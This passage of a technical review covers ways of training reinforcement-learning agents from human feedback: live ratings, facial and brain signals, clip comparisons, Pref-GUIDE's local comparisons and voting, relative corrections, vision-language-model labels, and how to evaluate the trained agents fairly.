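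An agent that learns from a model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the stand-in model wrongly predicts +1 whenever the agent stands in a certain corner of the maze. DDPG will learn that the corner is a good place to be, with no trainer there to correct it. In the mazes, the penalty of 1 point per step limits the damage, provided the program caps the predictions at 1. DQN-TAMER avoids this risk by letting the trainer's influence fade until the agent learns only from the score, but that requires a useful score.

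### One person and several robots

A trainer's time is also used more efficiently if several agents learn from it at once. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, had one person guide a team of three robots in a game of hide-and-seek against three faster opponents. The person controlled one robot for a while and then switched to another, rather than rating them. A simple program made the other robots chase the nearest opponent.

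The robots first learned to imitate the simple program from plentiful recordings. As part of this training, they learned to predict the whole team's moves from what one robot could see, so the encoder had to represent where the teammates were going. Ji and colleagues then froze the encoder, as in Deep TAMER, and trained only the last layers on the human data. With 40 minutes of guidance, the team caught all its opponents in 84.2 per cent of simulated games, compared with 36.4 per cent for the simple program. With physical robots, the figures were 80 and 55 per cent.

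It would be difficult to get the same result from ratings. A takeover identifies the robot and demonstrates what it should have done. If the trainer of a three-robot team presses "bad", the program has to infer which robot and which action the signal refers to, and the trainer can't hover one mouse over three scales at once. However, takeovers require a trainer who can play the game.

### Reading the trainer's face

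People often react to a machine without meaning to teach it, for instance by frowning at a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck. Poole and Lee distinguish three kinds of feedback: explicit feedback such as key presses, implicit feedback such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback from biological signals such as brain activity. Implicit and intrinsic feedback could be much denser than key presses because they require no extra effort from the trainer.

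Arakawa and colleagues used DQN-TAMER to train a robot car with feedback from a person's facial expressions. A network sorted the expressions captured by a camera into eight categories. The car treated happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned to navigate its maze.

Random errors of this kind do limited harm. If 15 per cent of the signals for a good action are reversed, its average rating falls from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The average for a bad action likewise rises from −1 to −0.7, so the agent still ranks the two correctly once it has enough feedback. Systematic errors don't average out. If a person frowns whenever they concentrate, the agent will learn to avoid difficult situations, however well it handles them.

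The car's trainer knew that the robot was watching, but the people studied in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did not know how the researchers would use their reactions. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. A network then learned to predict the reward from their face and head movements around the time of each event. The taxi was not part of the network's input, so the researchers could try the same network on other tasks.

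Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing, they scored between −0.18 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.21. Only one did significantly better than chance. The network also beat chance on episodes that Cui and colleagues had kept out of its training data (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.02 without hand-made labels of the participants' gestures).

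In a live test with ten new people, nine of the taxis did better than one driving at random. In seven sessions, the agent ended up favouring a ranking of the objects that leads to the best behaviour. These results are encouraging given that the people weren't trying to teach, but the problem was much smaller than learning from pixels. The agent could already drive for any given ranking, and three objects can be ranked in only six ways.

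The network also worked to some extent on a real robot that sorted cans for recycling. Averaged over the participants, its ranking of eight recorded movements correlated with the correct ranking at 0.70 (p = 0.034). But the participants sat in a quiet room with nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues note that people in everyday settings attend to their own tasks, so a robot would first have to work out whether a reaction is related to it. They also warn that companies could use the method to read people's reactions to advertising or political messages without consent.

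### Detecting errors with electrodes

When people notice a mistake, their brain produces an error-related potential, a pattern of voltage changes that electroencephalography (EEG) measures with electrodes on the scalp. According to Poole and Lee, the pattern has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one after 200 to 500 milliseconds. That would make it far easier to match feedback to actions than with key presses. Some delay would remain in Bowling, because a trainer who waits for the pins to fall notices the mistake only then.

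Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used such signals to train a simulated robot arm to put a can in its place without hitting other objects. A network estimated the probability *p* that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received 1 − *p* as additional reward. The network was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings they used. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent with a detailed hand-written reward and none with only the reward for success and the penalty for collisions.

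The signals came from an existing dataset, recorded while people observed a real robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. The program replayed them during training, so nobody watched this arm. Kim and colleagues say that the replayed signals were aligned in time, but they don't say how the program decided which of the arm's movements to pair with a recorded reaction to an error. If it used a rule, the rule already had to encode which movements were wrong, and the experiment tested a simulated trainer with realistic mistakes. Without such a rule, the signals contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and something else must explain the improvement.

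It is also unclear how much weight such a signal should get. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight on a similar task with the same kind of recordings:

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
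| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 worked best, while 0.5 was worse than no brain signal. The paper suggests that a high weight amplifies the noise and makes the arm too cautious. But the standard deviations of the success rates are between 0.32 and 0.45, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The paper also claims fewer collisions with small and moderate weights, but the table supports this only weakly at 0.3 and not at the other weights.

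In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, which extends the first of these experiments, Kim (2025) found the best results at a weight of 0.7, the highest tested. The arm trained for 150,000 steps instead of 250,000, and the reward was 1 − *p*, whereas Kim, Shin and Jang used 0.5 − *p*. The first formula is never negative, so it can create positive circuits. The second is zero when the network is undecided and negative when it considers an error more likely than not. With either formula, a designer can't take the weight from one of these experiments and use it in another task.

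### Measuring blood flow instead

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG but is much slower. In Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds, longer than the 4-second maximum assumed in Deep TAMER for Bowling.

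Their 25 participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. A classifier had to tell from a few seconds of signal whether the agent was acting well or badly, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.67. With a third category for the worst behaviour, the score fell to 0.46. Random guesses on evenly divided data would score about 0.5 and 0.33. A small sample of a person's own data raised the two scores by 17 and 41 per cent, because people's signals differ so much.

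In a follow-up study, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used these recordings to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. They compared several ways of using the signal and found that adding it to the action values that the agent learned from worked best, while adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Knox and Stone had also found reward shaping to be one of the less reliable ways to use human feedback, though with key presses and much simpler tasks.

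Santaniello and colleagues then randomly reversed a growing share of the classifier's outputs. The agent's performance fell towards that of an agent that learned from the same recorded movements without the brain signal. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the classifier's output rather than from the extra data or some side effect of the method. A similar test would have resolved the doubts about the replayed EEG.

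Adding the brain data improved learning only early in training, until the robot succeeded in more than about 20 per cent of its attempts. This may be because mistakes become rarer as an agent improves, so a larger share of the reported errors are false alarms. Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, for good and bad actions alike. If half of the actions are bad, 80 per cent of its error reports are correct. If only one action in 20 is bad, it correctly flags 4 per cent of all actions as errors and wrongly flags another 19 per cent, so about five out of six reports are false alarms.

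These classifiers also need labelled examples before they can classify anyone's reactions. In both fNIRS studies, the labels came from programs that already performed the task almost perfectly, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged differently. If no program can perform or score the task, someone would first have to rate the agent deliberately to provide the labels, or the classifier would have to be trained on an easier task and then used on the harder one, which worked to some extent for the face classifier when the robot sorted cans.

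## Using comparisons when ratings drift or trainers disagree

GUIDE's stand-in model learns to predict ratings, so its predictions become less accurate if the trainer's standards change during the session. With comparisons, the trainer only has to decide which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A trainer whose standards have risen may think less of both but will usually still put them in the same order.

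### From a choice to a reward

The trainer watches two short clips and picks the better one. The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those predictions over each clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests, turns the two sums into the probability that the trainer picks clip 1:

P₁ = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

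Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

−[ μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln (1 − P₁) ]

If the trainer picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. The values are reversed if the trainer picks clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the model gives one Bowling throw a total of 1.0 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so P₁, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first throw, is 0.65. If the trainer picks the first throw, the loss is 0.44, and a gradient of size 0.35 on each total widens the gap between them. If the trainer picks the second throw, the loss is 1.04, and a gradient of size 0.65 lowers the first total and raises the second. A surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one. For a tie, the loss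 is lowest when the totals are equal.

Only the difference between the two totals matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore still work when a trainer becomes stricter about everything, but they leave the model without a zero point. Without one, an agent that adds up rewards may circle forever or end the episode early. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because an ending can reveal what the task is. When all episodes are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the missing zero point does no harm.

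People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predicted probability that the trainer picks clip 1 from P₁ to 0.9 P₁ + 0.05. If the model puts clip 1 ahead by 10 and the trainer picks clip 2 by mistake, this assumption lowers the loss from 10 to 3.

Feedback delay is no longer a problem, since the trainer's answer refers to two whole clips. Assigning credit within a clip is still a problem because the loss, like TAMER's, depends only on totals.

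### Thousands of comparisons and weeks of play

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small tasks or with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In their system, the agent learns from the predicted rewards. At the same time, a program picks pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, and a person compares the clips in each pair to provide new training data.

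"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, mostly with contractors who had read a short description of the task. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. The Atari agents did less well with 5,500 comparisons, though they learned a good deal in most games. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat one that used a similar algorithm to learn from the game's score.

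The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take roughly five to eight hours. The Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps of a fifteenth of a second each, or about 39 days of play, and people saw clips covering about half a per cent of it. This is the main difference from Deep TAMER, whose agent played for only 15 minutes, with the trainer watching throughout.

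Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. However, when they tested comparisons against scores, the scores came from a program that reported the exact total reward of each clip. In the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from these perfect scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where the program passed on little more than the sign of each reward, neither was consistently better. The experiment shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from, but it doesn't show whether they help when ratings drift, because the program's scores never drifted.

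When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. They conclude that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns, which matters for any system that keeps training after the trainer leaves. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new answers carried enough weight, a limit that Deep TAMER's buffer lacks.

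### PEBBLE

Many early comparisons are wasted because an untrained agent moves at random and its clips all look equally bad. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by adding demonstrations. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a way that doesn't need a demonstrator. Before anyone gives feedback, their agent spends 10,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states. Its reward for reaching a state *s* is

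r = log ‖ s − sₖ ‖

where *s*ₖ is the *k*-th nearest of the states it has already visited. The farther a state lies from earlier ones, the higher the reward. The trainer then has more varied behaviour to compare from the start.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience, recalculating every stored reward after each update of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that discard old experience, because its stored rewards become outdated as the model changes. PEBBLE can recalculate these rewards because they are the model's own predictions. A program can't do the same with live ratings that a trainer gave earlier.

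PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 comparisons from a simulated trainer. An improved version of the 2017 method used up to 2,100 comparisons and did not match the corresponding agent trained on the true reward. The budgets were larger for robot-arm tasks, ranging from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

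The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, while the 2017 experiments used 900. The ratio is only a rough indication, because the trainers in both cases had designed the method and neither paper reports a score for the backflips. In another demonstration, a simulated walker had reached the maximum score of its hand-written reward while hopping on one leg. An agent trained with 200 human comparisons learned to walk on both legs.

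### What the trainer gives up

A person who compares clips is no longer watching the agent live. In PEBBLE's walking task, the program asked for up to 140 comparisons at once, which takes 7 to 12 minutes at the contractors' speed. The agent then practised for 20,000 steps before the program asked again. The agent can't respond to an answer immediately, and the person and the agent take turns waiting. This is acceptable with a simulator that runs faster than real time, but much less so with a physical robot.

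Comparisons are also slower to collect than ratings. In ten minutes, a contractor could make 120 to 200 comparisons, while a GUIDE trainer produces 1,200 ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that counting answers makes comparisons look more efficient than they are, because each one requires a person to assess two pieces of behaviour instead of one.

### Making comparisons from live ratings

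*Pref-GUIDE*, by Ji and Chen, aims to get the benefit of comparisons without asking the trainer for any. The trainer rates the agent live, as in GUIDE, and a program compares the ratings afterwards. It assumes that a trainer's standard hardly changes within a few seconds, so it only compares ratings that are close together in time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds. Each rating belongs to a short piece of behaviour, consisting of three images and the agent's actions.
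2. Form every possible pair in the window, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the rating range, record a tie. Otherwise, record a preference for the behaviour with the higher rating.
4. Move the window forward by one rating and repeat. When all windows are done, train a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the limit for a tie is a difference of 0.1, so ratings of 0.62 and 0.55 count as a tie, while 0.62 and 0.30 count as a preference. Suppose the trainer becomes stricter, and the rating for the same behaviour falls from 0.6 to −0.2 over ten minutes. Within a five-second window, the drift is less than 0.01, which is too small to create a false preference. Over the full ten minutes it is 0.8, enough to make a mediocre early action look better than a good late one.

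Ten minutes contain 1,200 ratings and 1,191 windows. Because the windows overlap, many pairs appear more than once, and the number of distinct pairs is

1,199 + 1,198 + … + 1,191 = 10,755

The published algorithm adds the pairs from every window, including repeats, for a total of 53,595 entries. Two neighbouring ratings appear together in nine windows, but two ratings nine places apart appear together in only one, so the pairs most likely to be ties get the most weight in training. A designer could remove the repeats to balance the weights.

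The 10,755 pairs also contain less information than the 1,200 ratings behind them, because the program discards the size of each difference and every comparison between distant moments. It keeps only which of two nearby moments was rated higher, the part of the ratings that drift affects least.

Converting ratings to comparisons also helps when a trainer looks away and leaves the mouse at +1. GUIDE's model learns that everything in that period was excellent. Pref-GUIDE records only ties, so its model learns that the pieces of behaviour were about equally good. That may also be wrong, but it doesn't falsely mark them all as excellent.

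However, local comparisons are probably more sensitive to errors in the assumed delay. If the ratings arrive a second later than the program assumes, each one belongs to behaviour two places earlier in a window of only ten. A wrong delay makes it hard to learn from fast changes, which Pref-GUIDE relies on entirely, while a model that learns from the ratings directly can still pick up slow changes, such as a good minute after a bad one.

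### Did the ratings really drift?

Ji and Chen support the idea of drift with plots of all 50 GUIDE trainers' ratings. They passed the images from each piece of behaviour through DINO, a pretrained image encoder, and plotted the results in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together. If ratings depended only on behaviour, neighbouring points should have similar ratings. In the two maze tasks, high and low ratings were mixed together, though this was less obvious in Bowling.

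They also looked at individual examples from one trainer. For each task, they took eight pieces of behaviour and paired each with its nearest neighbour on the map from at least 100 time steps (about 50 seconds) earlier or later. The paired images looked nearly identical, but their ratings were very different.

These plots are not enough to establish drift. t-SNE distorts distances when it projects the data into two dimensions, so points that appear close together may differ in ways that should affect their ratings. An image encoder can also miss a small object such as the treasure. Because it processes only images, it can't distinguish between different actions taken from similar views. For example, an agent at a junction deserves a different rating for turning towards the treasure than for turning away.

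Even if the behaviour was the same, the plots don't separate drift from noise. A careless trainer who moves the mouse at random would produce the same mixture of colours as a careful one whose standards rise. With drift, later ratings of similar behaviour should be consistently lower, or the differences between ratings should grow with the time between them, but the plots show neither pattern.

A better check would be to show the trainer the same recorded clip at the beginning, middle and end of a session, hidden among live play. If the ratings fall steadily, the trainer has become stricter. If they vary without a trend, the problem is noise, and averaging more ratings would help more than local comparisons. The dog study, which scripted the third attempt, is stronger evidence that people's standards shift, though it covers only a few minutes of a much simpler task.

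One of Ji and Chen's own experiments provides better evidence of drift than the plots. When they removed the window and compared ratings from the whole session, the agents did worse. If the ratings varied only through random noise, there would be no reason to prefer nearby ones, and distant ones would often be more useful because the behaviour differs more. The result fits drift, although slow changes in attention or mood could have the same effect.

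### Combining 50 trainers

The windows deal with changes in one trainer's ratings, but not with ratings that are poor throughout. Ji and Chen therefore add a version with voting. They first train a separate reward model for each of the 50 trainers. Each model then gives every pair of behaviour segments a score of 1 if it predicts a clearly higher reward for the first, 0 if clearly higher for the second, and 0.5 if the predictions are close. The average score becomes the pair's label, and they train a final reward model on these labels.

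Suppose 30 models rate the first piece of behaviour higher, 10 rate the second higher and 10 rate them equally. Counting each tie as half, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the final model predicts a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.85. A majority vote would make the label 1, and training would keep widening the reward gap as if all 50 models had rated the first piece higher.

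The models can vote on behaviour that their trainers never saw, so the trainers don't have to rate the same recordings. But the threshold below which a predicted difference counts as a tie is harder to set than it is for ratings, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the scale of a model's output in advance. With the same threshold, a model that predicts larger differences will produce fewer ties. Putting all the models on a common scale before the vote would avoid this.

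### What changed after the trainers left

Ji and Chen reused GUIDE's recorded ratings and the agents saved when the trainers stopped, without running new sessions with people. They changed only the reward model that guided further training, which lasted another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. Because the competing methods started from the same saved agents, the results isolate the effect of the reward model, which GUIDE's comparison with c-Deep TAMER could not do.

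With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, comparisons from a single trainer worked significantly better than GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. A likely explanation is that small rating differences within five seconds are mostly noise when a trainer pays little attention. GUIDE's model can average that noise over the whole session, while the comparisons turn some of it into firm preferences.

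Voting did best with both groups of trainers. In both mazes, agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with a reward that experts had designed from distances, the visibility of the target and the area explored. So people's ratings can produce a better training signal than this formula, but a different formula might have outperformed voting.

The comparison with GUIDE is also unequal in human time. A GUIDE agent learns from ten minutes of one person's ratings, while voting across 50 people in the mazes uses 500 minutes. Ji and Chen tested whether voting is the best way to use that much feedback by training one model on everybody's data together. This model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where trainers presumably had more room to disagree. Their text also claims that voting was better in all three tasks, which contradicts the Bowling result. Labels that recorded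 the degree of agreement worked better than a plain majority vote.

Removing the rule for ties also made the single-trainer version worse, which suggests that small differences between ratings often mean nothing. All these tests used the 15 trainers with the best cognitive scores, so they don't show which parts matter most when feedback is poor.

Models from trainers with low cognitive scores voted with the majority about as often as the other models. In Find Treasure, for example, the bottom 15 trainers made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models supplied 29.8 per cent of the winning votes. Ji and Chen take this as a sign of balanced influence. So the test scores barely predicted whose model would agree with the majority, though they had predicted who would train a better agent live. Perhaps the weaker trainers' models contained more useful information than their live results suggested,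 or perhaps all the models agreed with the majority only a little more often than chance.

The recordings came from GUIDE, so nobody has watched and rated an agent that learned from these comparisons. As with GUIDE, it is also unclear how much a stand-in model adds to the environment reward.

### When there is no right answer to vote on

Voting assumes that trainers want roughly the same thing and disagree because of mistakes, which is reasonable in Find Treasure. But suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and 25 people want it to go left and 25 right. The average label is 0.5, so the final model scores both directions equally, and the robot will go against what half of its users want at every obstacle.

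*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead clusters users by their feedback. That makes more sense when the differences between users reflect taste, but it requires enough feedback from each user to tell which cluster they belong to. With ten minutes of ratings, a distracted trainer could easily look like someone with unusual preferences.

A majority can also depend on unreliable people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined judgements about whether text was harmful and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority view on nearly one prompt in five. Although judging text is a different task, a designer can easily run the same check here by repeating the vote without the least consistent trainers and counting how many labels change. If many do, the consensus is too fragile to train on.

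### Choosing what to ask for

Besides rating behavior live or comparing clips, a person can say how an action should change, or let a vision-language model make the comparisons. Such a model takes images and text as input and answers in text.

| Type of feedback | What the person does | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ratings | rates the agent while it acts | agents that must improve within minutes | delay, drift and lapses of attention |
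| Clip comparisons | picks the better of two recordings | tasks with a fast simulator | slow to collect, and the agent needs many steps |
| Relative corrections | says "more to the left" or "less" | actions that vary along a scale | little help when the behaviour has to change completely |
| Labels from a vision-language model | describes the goal and checks a sample of labels | goals that are visible and easy to describe | systematic errors and no knowledge of the trainer's taste |

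Live ratings make the most sense when the agent has little time to practise and the trainer wants to see it respond. If the trainer will leave before the agent has finished learning, converting the ratings into local comparisons requires no extra work from the trainer. The conversion is worth doing with an attentive trainer, but with one careless trainer it may be no better than learning from the ratings directly.

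Clip comparisons become much cheaper if the designer can write down even a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a reward fixed and train a network on comparisons to correct it:

r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here *r*₀ is the rough reward and *r*′ is the learned correction. For a robot arm opening a window, *r*₀ increased as the hand got closer to the handle. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total, 20 after every 10,000 steps. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, which made little progress with so few comparisons.

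The screen showed the volunteers the true total reward of each clip, which they could use when they weren't sure. Cao and colleagues report that people often picked the clip with the lower total anyway, because the other one looked clumsy. Still, trainers wouldn't have this help on a task without a known reward, so such a task may need more than 400 comparisons. The arm also learned from a few dozen measurements instead of images. In the paper's image-based tasks, a simulated trainer supplied 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons.

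A rough reward also protects against wrong answers. In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues reversed some of a simulated trainer's choices:

| Share of answers reversed | Comparisons only | With a hand-written rough reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% success | 99% success |
| 15% | 2% success | 46% success |

The drop between 10 and 15 per cent shows that even this method needs fairly careful trainers. The method can still work with a poor rough reward. When the researchers reversed that reward's sign, the arm still learned to press the button, but it learned to unlock a door more slowly than with PEBBLE.

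Relative corrections contain more information than "good" or "bad" because they show which direction to look in for a better action. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict such corrections. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts a correction, the program applies it, and the two steps repeat until the action hardly changes. During training, the program guided every second episode this way, so the agent could also explore by itself and learn from the task's own reward.

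In a billiards game, a simulated trainer had to give five times as many ratings as corrections for the same improvement. For a four-legged robot navigating past obstacles, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, compared with almost ten times as many ratings. The researchers then gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, or nearly five seconds each, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses. Comparing clips takes about as long, so the advantage is that the agent needs so few corrections.

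The method requires actions with a clear direction. In the modified Bowling game, a trainer could ask for a higher release point, but "do nothing" and "bowl" have no scale between them. The method also works best for small adjustments. When a fault rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 corrections raised it to 82. In a very different building, corrections didn't help. With a limit of 60 degrees on each change, success went from 68 to 65 per cent, and without an effective limit it fell to 61 while collisions rose from 4 to 21 per cent. The agents received ball positions or distance readings, so the results don't show how many corrections they would need to learn from raw pixels.

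A vision-language model can compare thousands of images without getting tired, but its answers need checking. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70 per cent of the time in every task, while others did well in some tasks and poorly in others. Phi-3.5-Vision, for instance, reached 90 per cent on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft. Newer models may well do better. But if Gemini's errors had the same effect as the reversed answers in the button-pressing task, an error rate approaching 30 per cent would be far too high.

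Some errors are systematic. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) showed small models every pair of images in both orders, and on four robot-arm tasks they chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time. Because the second image is correct in only half of these comparisons, a model with this bias can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. A designer can ask about each pair in both orders and discard answers that contradict each other.

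The same paper also limits the damage from bad labels by turning the learned reward into a potential for reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Even when labels were close to random, its agents did no worse than agents trained only on the task's sparse reward, while a method that used the labels without a potential did worse. This protection requires the task to have its own reward, even if it is rare.

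Vision-language models also make it practical to ask for more than a choice between two images. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers settled on pairs partly because they are easy for people, and it has a model rank several outcomes at once. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, but a model that favours certain positions could distort all ten. Before using a model's pairwise choices or rankings, the designer should have the trainer judge about a hundred of the same pairs. If the trainer and the model disagree on many of them, the model may be judging a different goal from the trainer's.

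## Testing the trained agent and recognising failure

The trainer's feedback shapes the agent, so it can't be the only measure of the agent's performance. The designer needs a separate test and has to plan most of it before the first training session.

### A score the agent never sees

The test needs a task score that a program records at every step but never passes to the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* did this in Minecraft. The score rose by 200 when the agent reached the gold block and fell by 1 at every step, so a failed attempt of 200 steps scored −200. The agent received only the trainer's signals.

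A single measure may not be enough to tell whether an agent has learned a task. For the walk around the edge of the room, Arumugam and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for reaching corners would stay in one, so they instead recorded the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it. By the end, all three agents kept a fairly steady distance, which on its own would have looked like success. But the angle showed that Deep TAMER kept stopping and that linear COACH followed no pattern.

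GUIDE and DQN-TAMER learn from the environment reward, so that score isn't hidden from them, but the designer can still test them in separate episodes with learning switched off. If the game shows the score on screen, it is also worth cropping the score out of the agent's images.

### Equal trainer time and equal agent steps

A method's efficiency can look very different depending on whether it is measured in trainer time or agent steps. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent 18 to 31 times as long on their comparisons as a Deep TAMER trainer spends on a session, but the agents they trained took nearly 2,800 times as many steps as Deep TAMER's. Trainer time matters if people are expensive, and the number of steps matters if the agent is a robot.

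Warnell and colleagues compared methods by clock time. This favoured A3C, whose 16 copies together play four hours of Bowling in 15 minutes even at normal speed, but A3C still learned nothing useful. In Minecraft, the researchers slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed so that trainers could react, so each step took five times as much of the trainer's time. Trainer time also includes practice, such as the ten minutes in the original Bowling study.

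The report should also include the number of network updates. *CREW* lists an average of 1,358 updates for its version of Deep TAMER in five minutes of Bowling, against 600 for the ordinary algorithms, so some of Deep TAMER's ten-point lead in that game may have come from extra updates. But the ordinary algorithms used 240 samples per update, while Deep TAMER used 16, so we can't tell from the count alone which method had the advantage. In Find Treasure, the update counts were close, at 1,115 and 1,200.

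### Trainers who did not build the system

The two researchers who trained Deep COACH had helped design it. They did a warm-up run before each reported run, and the team had chosen the settings through long, informal tuning. Their results show what the method can do with expert trainers. To find out how well it works for other people, the designer should tune it with one group, then recruit a second group and randomly assign its members to methods without telling them which is new.

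A study with nine trainers per method can reliably detect only large effects. With a standard significance test, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. With 50 trainers per method, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations.

The report should count each trainer's praise and criticism signals separately, because the balance between them can be a sign of loops. It should also show how much results vary across trainers. Six of the nine Deep TAMER trainers produced an agent that outscored them, but with so few trainers the true share could be from 30 to 93 per cent. If 33 of 50 trainers had done so, the range would be 51 to 79 per cent.

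An average score can hide the fact that some trainers' agents learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by plotting, for each score, the percentage of trainers whose agents reached it. In both mazes, more trainers had agents that reached these scores with GUIDE than with c-Deep TAMER, while in Bowling the two methods were close.

### New conditions, then no trainer

The agent should face situations it did not meet in training, such as new mazes or starting positions. Each test also needs enough episodes to give a reliable score. At a success rate of around 50 per cent, 100 episodes leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In Bowling, the GUIDE and CREW studies tested each saved agent on only one game, which leaves a much larger margin. If the designer picks the best of several saved agents, that agent should be scored again on new episodes, because its lead is probably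 partly luck.

After the trainer leaves, the designer should continue training two copies of the same saved agent, one with the stand-in model and one without it. The GUIDE study did not include this comparison. A third copy with learning switched off shows whether further training helps at all. The tests should run for as long as the agent will learn unattended, because an agent may improve for a while before it starts to exploit the model.

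### How far the published results can be compared

The main studies differ in nearly everything that affects a result:

| Study and method | Trainers | Trainer time per agent | What the agent receives | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, TAMER | 9 | about 15 min | 21 measurements of the board | Tetris |
| Warnell and colleagues, Deep TAMER | 9 | 15 min | two greyscale images, 160 × 160 | Atari Bowling |
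| Christiano and colleagues, comparisons | contractors | roughly 5 to 8 hours | screen images | seven Atari games |
| Arakawa and colleagues, DQN-TAMER | a program | none | a few numbers | Maze, Taxi |
| Arumugam and colleagues, Deep COACH | 2 of the researchers | 10 to 15 min | colour images, 84 × 84 | two Minecraft tasks |
| *CREW*, c-Deep TAMER | 50 | 5 min for Bowling, 10 min per maze | images, 100 × 100 | modified Bowling, two mazes |
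| Zhang and colleagues, GUIDE | 50 | 10 min | images | the same three |
| *Pref-GUIDE* | GUIDE's recordings | no new time | images | the same three |

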